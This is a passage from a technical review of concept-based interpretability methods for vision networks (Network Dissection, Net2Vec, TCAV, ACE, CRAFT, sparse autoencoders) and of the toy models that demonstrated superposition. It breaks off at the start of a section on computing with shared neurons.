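where σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1, and K is the number of filters. Training adjusts the weights until the prediction matches the labelled pixels as closely as possible. The list of weights is the concept's vector. A single-unit detector is the special case in which only one weight differs from zero, so the weights show whether one filter is enough.

Fong and Vedaldi found that most concepts need several filters, and that many filters help encode several concepts. The vectors they learned for combining filters also described the concepts, and the relations between them, better than single filters did. The number of filters can still be small. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) reports that Fong and Vedaldi recommended 16 for objects, and uses a version with 16 filters as one of its baselines.

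These findings are compatible with the rotation experiment. If a concept uses 16 of 256 filters, some of those filters will overlap with it enough to pass the 0.04 threshold. A random rotation spreads the concept over all 256 filters and few of them pass, so the choice of axes matters. Together, the two studies support a view between the local and distributed extremes, in which a vision network concentrates a concept on a few filters that it also uses for other concepts.

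It's less clear whether this sharing is superposition. A filter that responds to legs would help encode horses, dogs and tables, which would be composition in Olah's sense, with no interference between unrelated features. A filter that responds to both horses and jets would be a better candidate for superposition. Net2Vec's weights do not distinguish these cases, because they show only that a filter is useful for a concept. A network with 256 filters could also encode 1,197 concepts without superposition, because it can describe many objects with a smaller number of shared properties.

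### The limits of a supplied list

Both methods depend on Broden's concepts. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit scores badly if it matches a concept that people understand but Broden lacks. People described one AlexNet unit as a window detector, while the program labelled it "chequered", a texture. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, object that Network Dissection equates matching a listed concept with being interpretable.

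Keeping only the best label per unit also hides polysemantic neurons. Bau and colleagues show one unit in the classifier GoogLeNet that responds to horses and dogs, and another that responds to white ellipsoids and jets. Each adds at most one concept to the count, so a unit with two unrelated meanings can look like a unit with one.

Net2Vec isn't restricted to single units, but it needs labels for every concept it looks for. A good prediction shows that the concept can be predicted from a weighted sum of the layer's filters, but not that later layers use the same weights. It also gives no information about features that nobody labelled. Concept activation vectors, which also appeared around 2018, depend on named examples too.

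### Do larger models have clearer units?

In Network Dissection, the ranking of networks by interpretability depends on how detectors are counted. By number of unique detectors in the last convolutional layer, ResNet came first, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, which suggested that deeper and better networks are easier to interpret. But this measure favours layers with more units, and when Zhou and colleagues divided it by the number of units, VGG came first. Tripling the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer to 768 units also produced many more unique detectors at almost the same accuracy, while widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 made no significant difference. Bau and colleagues thought that the network might have reached the limit of its ability to separate concepts, or that the task might not need more of them.

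Later tests measured whether people can predict a unit's behaviour, without using a list of concepts. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested 767 units from nine models. Participants saw images that excite a unit strongly and images that excite it weakly, then chose which of two new images excites it more, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

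Larger models might be expected to do better partly because they have more units and so might not need to store features in superposition. The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and their training sets from about one million to 400 million images. Neither larger models nor larger training sets improved the scores. Participants shown natural images scored around 80% for every model, and they did worse on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. Artificial images optimised to excite a unit were less helpful than natural ones for every model.

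The score of 80% also overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new images came from the extremes of the unit's range. When Zimmermann and colleagues took the new images from the 99th percentile of activations instead of the very top, performance dropped sharply, and it was close to chance when the explanation used artificial images. People who recognise what activates a unit most may therefore understand little about its ordinary behaviour.

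Colin and colleagues found a flaw in this test. They replaced the strongly exciting examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about it. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32, because they could use the weakly exciting images to rule out an answer without knowing what the unit detects. ResNet-50 had scored higher in the original study, 83% against 80%, but it was only 23 points above its baseline, while the transformer was about 27 points above its own. Small differences between models in the original study are therefore unreliable, although the sharp drop on harder images does not depend on comparing models.

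Their own study used directions from sparse autoencoders instead of single units. For each direction, participants saw example images and then either clicked where they expected it to respond in a new image or described it in words. The table shows the click score, where chance is 50, and the average similarity between different people's descriptions.

| Vision transformer | Training | Click score | Similarity of descriptions |
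|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | supervised | 86 | 0.519 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | supervised | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| CLIP | images and text | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | images without labels | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | images and text | 71.4 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | images without labels | 71 | 0.433 |

The four general-purpose models are about the same size as ViT-B, so size cannot explain why they did worse. Colin and colleagues report that interpretability did not correlate with performance on any of three visual tasks. With six models, though, the study could detect only very strong correlations, and the estimates for classification were negative. The best predictor of interpretability was how tightly a direction's activity concentrates in one part of the image. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest scores on both measures in the table.

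Automated scores make it possible to test far more units. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel introduced one that agrees well with human results in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. According to Colin and colleagues, it shows that models differ mainly in how many very uninterpretable units they have, and these units have been linked to superposition. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes a way to run human studies for $720 instead of an estimated $108,000, and compares five methods for describing vision neurons. Linear Explanations, which describes a neuron as a weighted sum of several concepts, clearly performed best. Net2Vec describes a concept as a weighted sum of several neurons, so both methods treat the relation between neurons and concepts as many-to-many.

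Single units can still be informative outside vision. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) reports neurons with moderate but statistically significant selectivity for high-level concepts in TabPFN, a model for tabular data. How much the axes matter seems to vary between kinds of network. De Varda and colleagues cite work by Khosla and others (2026) in which units in convolutional networks and human sensory cortex come much closer to the best possible axes than residual-stream units in language models do. They suggest that vision and language may lie on a gradient, with language closer to a fully mixed code.

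## Concept activation vectors and automatic concept discovery

Network Dissection and Net2Vec can find only concepts that someone has already labelled in thousands of images. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which lets users define their own concepts by supplying examples, in one case just 30 pictures from a search engine. TCAV then measures how a trained classifier's output responds to the concept. The network needs no retraining, and the concept doesn't have to be one of its classes.

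### From examples to a score

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether stripes matter when a network recognises zebras. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations of one layer. For a convolutional layer, all the activation maps together become one long vector.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the striped activations from the random ones. The vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary, scaled to length 1, is the concept activation vector v.
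4. For each zebra picture x, compute how fast the network's zebra score h changes when the layer's activations f(x) move a tiny step along v. This is the directional derivative

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where the gradient ∇h lists how fast the score changes with each unit's activation.

5. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive.

Suppose a layer has two units and the classifier's vector for stripes is (0.6, 0.8). If the gradients for four zebra pictures are (2, 1), (1, 0.5), (−1, 1) and (−2, 0.5), the directional derivatives are 2.0, 1.0, 0.2 and −0.8. Three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The score uses only the sign of each derivative, so the third picture counts as much as the first, although its derivative is a tenth as large.

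Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with a different random set each time, and use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, the average expected for a meaningless concept. A concept can pass this test without mattering much. If the 500 scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 is highly significant.

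Analysts can also replace the random pictures with examples of rival concepts, such as dotted and meshed textures when the concept is stripes. The resulting vector measures whether an image is more striped than dotted or meshed. Many of the results below use these relative vectors.

### Zebras, captions and retinas

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. They found that stripes were relevant to the class "zebra", the colour red to "fire engine" and Siberian huskies to "dogsled". Dots also scored high for zebras in one middle layer of GoogLeNet, but that result failed the significance test. Among the vectors that passed, stripes always scored highest. Other results pointed to biases in the training data. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and one racial concept was relevant to "ping-pong ball".

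Most of these results are plausible, but that is weak evidence when nobody knows what the network uses. Kim and colleagues therefore built a test case where they could find out. They took pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption into each one. They then trained four networks on versions of this data that differed in the probability that a random word replaced the correct caption. A network could learn to classify by the picture, the caption or both. To see which it had learned, they measured its accuracy on pictures without captions.

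For cabs, the networks relied on the picture more than the caption at every level of caption noise, and the TCAV score for the picture was always high. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the captions became less reliable, and the TCAV score for the picture also rose.

They then tested whether people could tell from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that affect a network's output most, how much a network relied on the picture and how much on the caption. Fifty online workers looked at maps for networks trained with fully reliable or fully random captions, and rated the importance of the picture and the caption. The workers were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. This is good evidence against relying on saliency maps alone, but it doesn't compare them directly with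 TCAV, because no workers tried to draw the same conclusion from TCAV scores.

In the medical test, Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe) using photographs of the retina. For level 4, TCAV scores were high for the signs that doctors use and low for an irrelevant one. For level 1, a type of aneurysm that normally indicates a higher level also scored high, which matched the network's known error of often grading level 1 cases as level 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give this sign less weight at level 1.

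### Vectors that mix concepts

A classifier that separates striped pictures from random ones may use anything that the striped pictures have in common. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Explaining Explainability* using Elements, a synthetic dataset of coloured and textured shapes that let them control which properties occurred together. When all combinations were equally likely, the concept activation vectors for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity. When only triangles could be red, the similarity was slightly positive. When red and triangle always occurred together, the two vectors were nearly as similar as two vectors for the same concept.

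This overlap distorts TCAV scores. One class in the dataset, "striped triangles", depends only on texture and shape. When all combinations of colour, texture and shape were equally likely, only "striped" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers. When only triangles could be red, "red" scored high too. The network almost certainly didn't need the colour, since it correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle. Instead, the "red" vector partly represented "triangle". Vectors for concepts that exclude each other also often pointed in partly opposite directions, so the "red" vector also represented "not blue" and "not green".

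The choice of negative examples matters as much. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and built vectors for medical concepts such as irregular streaks. The classifiers were only 50 to 65% accurate with random images as negatives, and 60 to 75% accurate with images that doctors had labelled as lacking the concept. But with the labelled negatives, the vector for "regular vascular structures" was more similar to "irregular vascular structures" than to any other concept. It probably represented vascular structures of any sort, because the two concepts shared their negative examples.

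Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of vectors could give meaningful TCAV scores, although the scores had looked convincing. Many agreed across layers, and the irregular signs scored high for malignant cases, as a dermatologist would expect. The researchers recommend comparing the vectors of related concepts before interpreting any score, since a vector for "regular" that resembles the one for "irregular" suggests a problem.

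A concept vector can also encode position. If all the striped examples have their stripes on the left, the vector may represent "stripes on the left". Nicolson and colleagues suggest plotting the size of the vector's entries at each image position to detect this. The effect can be useful, because separate vectors for left and right can reveal whether a network treats the two sides differently.

### Different layers and different example sets

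An analyst has to choose a layer, and the choice can change the answer. Suppose f is the part of the network between an earlier and a later layer, and v₁ and v₂ are the vectors for one concept in the two layers. They have the same effect on the output for every activation vector a if

f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂

Nicolson and colleagues proved that f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂ can hold for every a only if f is the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats with every step of v₁. If M is a matrix for which Mv₁ = v₂, and g(a) = f(a) − Ma, then g(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂ − Ma − v₂ = g(a), so g is the repeating part. A trained network is very unlikely to contain such an f.

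Layers usually agree on whether a concept helps or hurts a class. Nicolson and colleagues scored this agreement from 0, when the layers split evenly, to 1, when they all agree. The average was 0.87 for a ResNet-50 trained on photographs and 0.84 for Elements. About 14% and 23% of the scores, respectively, were 0.5 or lower, meaning at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. For the class "tiger", only a late layer of the ResNet-50 suggested that stripes matter, although a classifier could detect stripes with more than 96% accuracy in every layer tested. Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing vectors for several layers.

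The vectors also depend on where the examples come from. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) computed vectors for the same 32 concepts in the same network, using two of the image collections in Broden, ADE20k and Pascal. Both sets of vectors detected their concepts well, with an average AUC of 92 for ADE20k and 88 for Pascal (50 is chance and 100 is perfect). Yet the two vectors for a concept were almost at right angles on average, with a mean cosine similarity of only about 0.08. For "rock", the similarity was slightly negative.

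Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the mix of images. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. They advise choosing examples similar to the network's own training data. This would reduce the problem, but it doesn't explain how two nearly perpendicular vectors can both detect rocks.

### Reading a concept and changing it

One explanation is that the best direction for detecting a concept usually differs from the direction along which the network represents it. Suppose that stripes add (1, 0) to a layer's activations, and that brightness, an unrelated property, adds varying amounts of (1, 1). The first unit detects stripes poorly because it also responds to brightness. The classifier does better with weights (1, −1), which cancel out brightness but point 45 degrees away from the direction of stripes.

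Suppose the zebra score depends only on the second unit, so its gradient is always (0, 1). Adding stripes changes only the first unit, so it has no effect on the score. But the directional derivative along the classifier's vector is −0.71 for every picture. The TCAV score is therefore 0, which wrongly implies that stripes always lower the zebra score.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, analysed this problem, which was already familiar in brain imaging. They call the classifier's weights a filter and the concept's own direction a pattern. A filter has to cancel everything else that varies in the data. This fits the result for ADE20k and Pascal, because different image collections contain different variation to cancel. Interference is the same problem, since a readout tilts away from other features to avoid their cross-talk. Park and colleagues' distinction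 between measuring a concept and intervening on it has the same source.

The fix is to estimate how the activations change with the concept label. For a yes-or-no label, this is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. In the example, this difference is (1, 0) if striped and random pictures are equally bright on average, but (1.5, 0.5) if the striped ones are brighter by 0.5. Subtracting averages removes the effect of variation unrelated to the concept but not the effect of correlated concepts, so it wouldn't have separated red from triangle in the Elements data.

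To test the repair, Pahde and colleagues inserted artificial concepts into images, such as a timestamp on some skin photographs, and found the true direction by comparing the activations for each image with and without the concept. The difference of averages was closer to this direction than the classifier's vector was in all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network on all three datasets. The classifier's vector was better for identifying which images contained the concept.

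Another test used a set of synthetic birds in which one body part determines the species, so an accurate network has to use that part. TCAV scores with the new vectors were as far from 0.5 as possible for all three networks tested. Scores with the classifier's vectors were closer to 0.5 for two of the three.

More accurate directions also made it easier to reduce a model's reliance on a spurious feature. Pahde and colleagues retrained a ResNet-18 that had learned to associate timestamps with melanoma, adding a penalty for sensitivity to the timestamp direction. Accuracy on images with timestamps rose from 0.54 to 0.73, compared with at most 0.60 using classifier vectors. However, accuracy on clean images fell from 0.84 to 0.76. Pahde and colleagues recommend the classifier's vector if the task is only to detect a concept.

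### Automatic discovery by clustering

TCAV can test a concept only after someone has thought of it. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, replaced the user's examples with pieces of the images themselves. Their method, ACE, works on one class at a time:

1. Take 50 images of the class and cut each into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, parts and textures. This gives 7,250 segments.
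2. Enlarge each segment to the size of a full image, run it through the network and record the activations of a late layer.
3. Group the activations into 25 clusters with k-means.
4. Keep the 40 segments nearest each cluster's centre, and discard clusters that are small or come from only a few images.
5. Treat each remaining cluster as a concept and compute its TCAV score.

Thirty people tried to spot the odd one out among six images, five of which showed the same concept. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for concepts that people had labelled. The test was easy, though, because ACE had already kept only the most typical segments. When participants described a concept in one word, 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym.

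Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether the concepts affected Inception V3's predictions. When they removed a class's five most important concepts from images the network had classified correctly, it misclassified more than 80% of them. They also scattered segments from a class's four most important concepts at random over a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes tested, the network still classified more than 80% of these collages correctly. The most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, not the ball, and 48 of 50 training images they checked contained a jersey.

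ACE sometimes returned several versions of what people would call one concept, such as wavy, calm and shiny sea. Ghorbani and colleagues could not tell whether the network distinguishes these or whether the clustering had split one concept into three. ACE also assigns each segment to exactly one cluster, even if the segment shows two things.

### CRAFT

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, removed the restriction to one concept per segment. They cut random rectangular crops from all the images that a network assigns to a class, including the ones it gets wrong, because the aim is to explain the network and not the human labels. The activations of n crops in a layer with p units form a table A with n rows and p columns. None of the entries is negative, because the layer's nonlinear function sets negative values to zero. CRAFT then looks for two smaller tables, also without negative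 entries, that minimise

‖A − UWᵀ‖²

In this non-negative matrix factorisation, each of the r columns of W is a concept's direction, and each row of U lists how much of each concept a crop contains. Because concepts can add to one another but not cancel, they tend to correspond to parts. For the class "chain saw", CRAFT found what looked like the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. A crop that shows both the blade and the jeans gets a positive weight for each.

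If a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the largest weight for it and repeats the factorisation in an earlier layer. About three quarters of participants thought a crop fitted the resulting sub-concept better than the original concept. In an odd-one-out test with five images, sub-concepts raised accuracy from 61% to 67% for lay people and from 70% to 75% for experts, but the experts' improvement was not statistically significant.

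CRAFT also replaces the TCAV score, which depends on gradients that tend to be noisy far from the output. It multiplies the concept weights by random numbers between 0 and 1, feeds the altered activations to the rest of the network and records the class score Y. The importance of concept i is

E[Var(Y | all other multipliers fixed)] / Var(Y)

which is the share of the variation that remains when only concept i can vary. Removing concepts in this order lowered the class score faster than removing them in the order of their TCAV scores.

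The most demanding test measured whether explanations help people predict a network's decisions on new images. The table shows participants' accuracy divided by that of people who saw no explanations, so 1 means no benefit.

| Task | Best saliency-type method | ACE | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf, with a biased network | 1.34 | 1.15 | 1.53 |
| Types of leaves | 1.13 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

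CRAFT helped greatly with the biased network and slightly with the leaves. On the foxes, both concept methods did worse than giving no explanation.

### One problem with different constraints

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed that k-means and matrix factorisation solve the same dictionary learning problem. Both approximate the matrix of activations A as a product of weights U and directions V, A ≈ UVᵀ, with the smallest possible squared error. They differ only in the constraints they place on U and V. The numbers below are for the last layer before the output of a ResNet-50, averaged over ten classes.

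| Method | Constraint | Reconstruction error | Share of zero weights | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means (ACE) | one concept per input, with weight 1 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| Principal component analysis | directions at right angles | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Non-negative factorisation (CRAFT) | no negative weights or directions | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Sparse autoencoder | a network computes the weights, and at most K are non-zero | not compared | not compared | not compared |

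Instability measures how much the directions change when the method is fitted to a different part of the data. Principal component analysis reconstructs best but gives the least stable directions. It can also miss a concept that appears in every image of a class, such as a dog's head in pictures of dogs, because it captures variation. K-means gives the most stable directions but the worst reconstructions. Fel and colleagues preferred non-negative factorisation as a compromise.

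A concept can help reconstruct a network's activations without affecting the classification, as grass might in a picture of a St Bernard. Importance therefore has to be calculated separately, which is simple in the last layer before the output. The class score there is a weighted sum of the activations, a·w + b, so if a = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + ..., concept i contributes exactly uᵢ(vᵢ·w). Fel and colleagues proved that four existing importance measures rank concepts optimally in this layer. In earlier layers, the contributions no longer simply add up.

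### Meeting sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders share this form, and recent work treats them as part of the same family. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, traces a line from TCAV through ACE to sparse autoencoders trained on large language models. TCAV requires people to supply named concepts, whereas a sparse autoencoder finds thousands of directions without labels, which people then have to interpret. In vision, researchers usually look at the images that activate a direction most and guess its meaning, a procedure that *Concept-SAE* (2025) describes as largely passive.

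Several methods therefore name directions that an autoencoder has already found. *CASL* (2026) trains a sparse autoencoder on an image-generating diffusion model, matches its features to human concepts using labelled examples, and then changes those features to check the effect. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026), which examines automatic grading of second-language speakers, trains the concept classifier on the autoencoder's sparse features instead of the raw activations. Building the vector from separate features is meant to mix fewer correlated concepts into it, but this can't help with concepts that always occur together.

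*Archetypal SAE* (2025) requires every dictionary direction to be a weighted average of real activations, to make dictionaries vary less between training runs. ACE's cluster centres are also averages of real activations, which may be one reason k-means was so stable in the comparison.

Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, extended the common form to concept bottleneck models, which first predict a list of named concepts and then choose a class from those predictions alone. They point out that concept bottleneck models and sparse autoencoders both combine concept directions with weights that are never negative. All such combinations form a cone. For instance, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can produce (1, 2) but not (1, −1). *Concepts from Representations* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to supply the bottleneck model's list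 of concepts, and a language model names each concept from its top images.

Sparse autoencoders that reconstruct equally well can have very different dictionaries after small changes in training. Rocchi and colleagues check a dictionary by its cone, the set of nonnegative combinations of its directions, which should contain the directions that a bottleneck model learned from human labels. Containment alone is too easy a test, since the cone of three directions spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane is the whole plane. They therefore also require that a few directions suffice for each human concept, and they combine several measures because none is enough by itself. They report that the autoencoders match human concepts best in an intermediate range of settings. A dictionary can pass and still contain many directions that correspond to no label. This is intended, but the test gives no information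 about those directions.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, compare sets of inputs instead of directions, much as Network Dissection compared sets of pixels. They represent a concept by the set of inputs that people would give a particular label, and a feature by the set of inputs that activate it. Searching for the feature that best matches a concept can then give a different pairing than searching for the concept that best matches a feature. For example, the feature that best detects dogs might be best described as detecting poodles.

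### How many directions there are

Concept methods and superposition research both assume that a network stores concepts as directions that need not be at right angles. Kim and colleagues noted that vectors for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, are often far from perpendicular, and called this natural. These vectors overlap because the concepts share meaning, in this case something about hair, so composition could explain the overlap without superposition. The cosine between two concept vectors does not distinguish composition from superposition, and overlap can also come from the choice of examples, as the Elements data show.

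CRAFT describes each input as a "superposition of concepts", citing Elhage and colleagues. It uses the word in Smolensky's older sense of a sum of patterns, since it looks for far fewer concepts than the layer has dimensions. Fel and colleagues (2023) come closest to the newer sense, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, in a footnote pointing out that the dictionaries for all classes together contain more directions than the layer has dimensions. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 units before its output and 1,000 classes, so three concepts per class are enough to exceed the number of dimensions. But the vegetation behind a chain saw and the vegetation behind a tractor may be the same concept counted twice, so the total is not an estimate of how many features the layer holds.

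In all these methods, the analyst sets the number of concepts. TCAV tests the ones that the user names, ACE starts from 25 clusters, and CRAFT fixes r in advance. Keeping the number small makes sense when the aim is to explain a decision to a person. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people to find concepts in images, and the share they recognised fell from 72% with eight concepts to 57% with 32. Most participants wanted no more than 32. This limit on what people can use is unrelated to how many directions a layer contains or why a network would let them overlap. The tests in this literature check whether people recognise a concept and whether the class score depends on it, and their results could be the same for a layer with 50 features as for one with 50,000.

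## The toy models that demonstrated superposition

A few years after Network Dissection, researchers at OpenAI spent thousands of hours studying the image classifier GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) neuron by neuron. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found that most neurons had an understandable meaning, such as detecting curves at a particular angle, and that some had several. Neuron 4e:55 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images generated to excite it as strongly as possible showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so it wasn't detecting something that cats and cars have in common.

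Polysemantic neurons were a serious obstacle, because the researchers wanted to read the network's algorithms from the weights between neurons. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 connections that nobody can examine separately.

Olah and colleagues found a possible explanation in one group of neurons. In a middle layer, one neuron detects cars from wheels at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top. The next layer has no pure car detector, and the network instead spreads "car" over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. They called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons for more important tasks. As long as cars and dogs don't appear together, a later layer can still distinguish them. There is plenty of room to spread features this way because a space with n dimensions has exponentially many almost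 perpendicular directions, though only n that are mutually perpendicular.

The car neurons are good evidence that the network could separate cars from dogs and then mixed them anyway, but they don't show that it mixed them because doing so saves neurons. Testing that would require changing how often the features occur and checking whether the network stores them differently, which is hard when its features are unknown.

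### Features that the researchers chose

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues solved this problem by making up the features. They imagined a large network with one neuron per feature and asked whether a smaller layer could store all its activations. Each input x is a list of n feature values. A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Each feature also has an importance Iᵢ, which sets the weight given to errors in that feature.

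The model compresses the n values into m numbers and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction in which the model stores feature i. To read the feature back, the model takes the dot product of h with the same direction and adds a bias bᵢ. ReLU then sets negative results to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training minimises

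L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

As a control, the researchers trained a linear model, which is identical except that it has no ReLU.

In the first experiment, 20 features had to fit into five dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. The linear model always stored the five most important features at right angles and ignored the other 15, much as principal component analysis would. The ReLU model did the same when every feature was always active, and it used the bias to predict the average value of the ignored features.

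As the features became sparser, the ReLU model began to store more than five of them. The less important features shared dimensions first, in antipodal pairs (two features stored in opposite directions). At high sparsity, every stored feature, including the most important ones, overlapped with others. A model with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved the same way.

### Why the ReLU matters

The linear model's loss is roughly the sum of two terms, based on earlier work by Saxe and others on linear networks:

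L ≈ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)², with the second sum over all pairs i ≠ j

The first term falls as the model represents more features, and Elhage and colleagues call this the feature benefit. The second term is interference. For two equally important features in one dimension, with weights w₁ and w₂, the formula simplifies to

L ≈ 1 + (1 − s)², where s = w₁² + w₂²

Storing only one feature gives s = 1 and the minimum loss of 1. Storing both as opposites, with weights 1 and −1, gives s = 2 and a loss of 2, the same loss as storing neither. A linear model therefore gains nothing from storing the second feature.

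With a ReLU, the sign of the interference matters. If only the first feature is active, with value 0.8, the readout of the second is −0.8, which the ReLU turns into the correct value, zero. Negative interference therefore causes no error when only one feature is active. The probability that several are active shrinks quickly as sparsity rises, so the loss depends increasingly on inputs with at most one active feature.

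### Two features in one dimension

We can calculate exactly when sharing a dimension helps in the smallest case, which has two independent, equally important features. Each is active with probability p = 1 − S and, when active, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

If the model stores them as opposites with no bias, it makes an error only when both are active. Suppose x₁ is larger than x₂. The readouts are x₁ − x₂ and 0, so both are wrong by x₂, the smaller value. The average square of the smaller of two such values is 1/6, and there are two errors, so the cost is

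p² · 2 · 1/6 = p²/3

If the model keeps one feature and predicts the other's mean, p/2, the cost is the variance of the feature it dropped:

p/3 − p²/4

| Probability that a feature is active | Both stored as opposites | One kept, mean predicted for the other |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.083 |
| 4/7 (about 0.57) | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 0.1 | 0.0033 | 0.031 |
| 0.01 | 0.00003 | 0.0033 |

The two losses are equal at p = 4/7. Below that, sharing gives the lower loss, and at p = 0.01 its loss is about 100 times lower. As p falls past 4/7, the lower of the two losses has a kink but no jump, while the best weights jump from (1, 0) to (1, −1). Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with water turning to ice.

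A less important feature has to be much rarer before sharing is worth the interference. If the second feature matters only a tenth as much as the first, the loss from sharing is 1.1p²/6, and the loss from dropping the second feature falls to a tenth of its previous value. Sharing then gives the lower loss only when p is below 0.16.

Elhage and colleagues trained ten models for each combination of sparsity and relative importance, with the second feature between a tenth and ten times as important as the first. The resulting phase diagram has three regions, in which the model does not store the second feature, gives it the whole dimension, or stores both features in opposite directions. A theoretical diagram based on the exact losses of these three arrangements looked much the same, apart from a blurry area where the regions meet.

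Tom McGrath of DeepMind, whose comment appears with the paper, solved the version without a bias exactly and found a fourth arrangement, in which both weights are about 0.71 and the model stores only the average of the two features. Its loss is again p/3 − p²/4, which is lower than the p/3 loss from keeping a single feature without a bias. McGrath also found that some of the transitions are gradual, which explains the blurry area.

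Shi and colleagues work through a version in which features are either on or off. When two such features are stored in opposite directions, a ReLU readout explains about 99% of each feature's variance at p = 0.01, while the best linear readout explains only half, however rare the features are. Most tests for word vectors and concept vectors used linear readouts, so a low score on one of them doesn't prove that a feature is absent.

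### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

With 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues measured what fraction of a dimension each feature received:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum includes j = i. For three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, the dot products between them are −½, so D = 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = 2/3. They had expected a smooth curve as sparsity changed, but the values clustered at a few fractions, each of which belongs to a regular shape:

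| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dimensions per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

A 30-dimensional layer contains many such shapes in perpendicular subspaces, so features in different shapes don't interfere. The arrangements resemble solutions to the Thomson problem, the problem of arranging electrons on a sphere to minimise their repulsion.

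When three features form a triangle, the model recovers a single active feature exactly, because its interference with the other two is negative. But three equally active features add up to zero, as Shi and colleagues point out, so no readout can distinguish this case from one in which no feature is active.

Neighbours in a pentagon are only 72 degrees apart, so each one picks up 0.31 of the other's value. This interference is positive, so a ReLU can't remove it without a negative bias. To remove it completely while still reading a value of 1 correctly, the model needs a bias of −0.45 and directions of squared length 1.45. A value of 0.5 then comes back as 0.28, and anything below 0.31 comes back as zero. The model can therefore represent more features, but it reads weak ones less accurately.

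Elhage and colleagues thought these shapes might be partly a quirk of the toy model, and expected superposition to carry over to real networks much more than the geometry would. They also found that as superposition formed, the models became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes designed to cause errors. Interference between features gives an attacker many small ways to disturb an important one.

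### Computing with shared neurons

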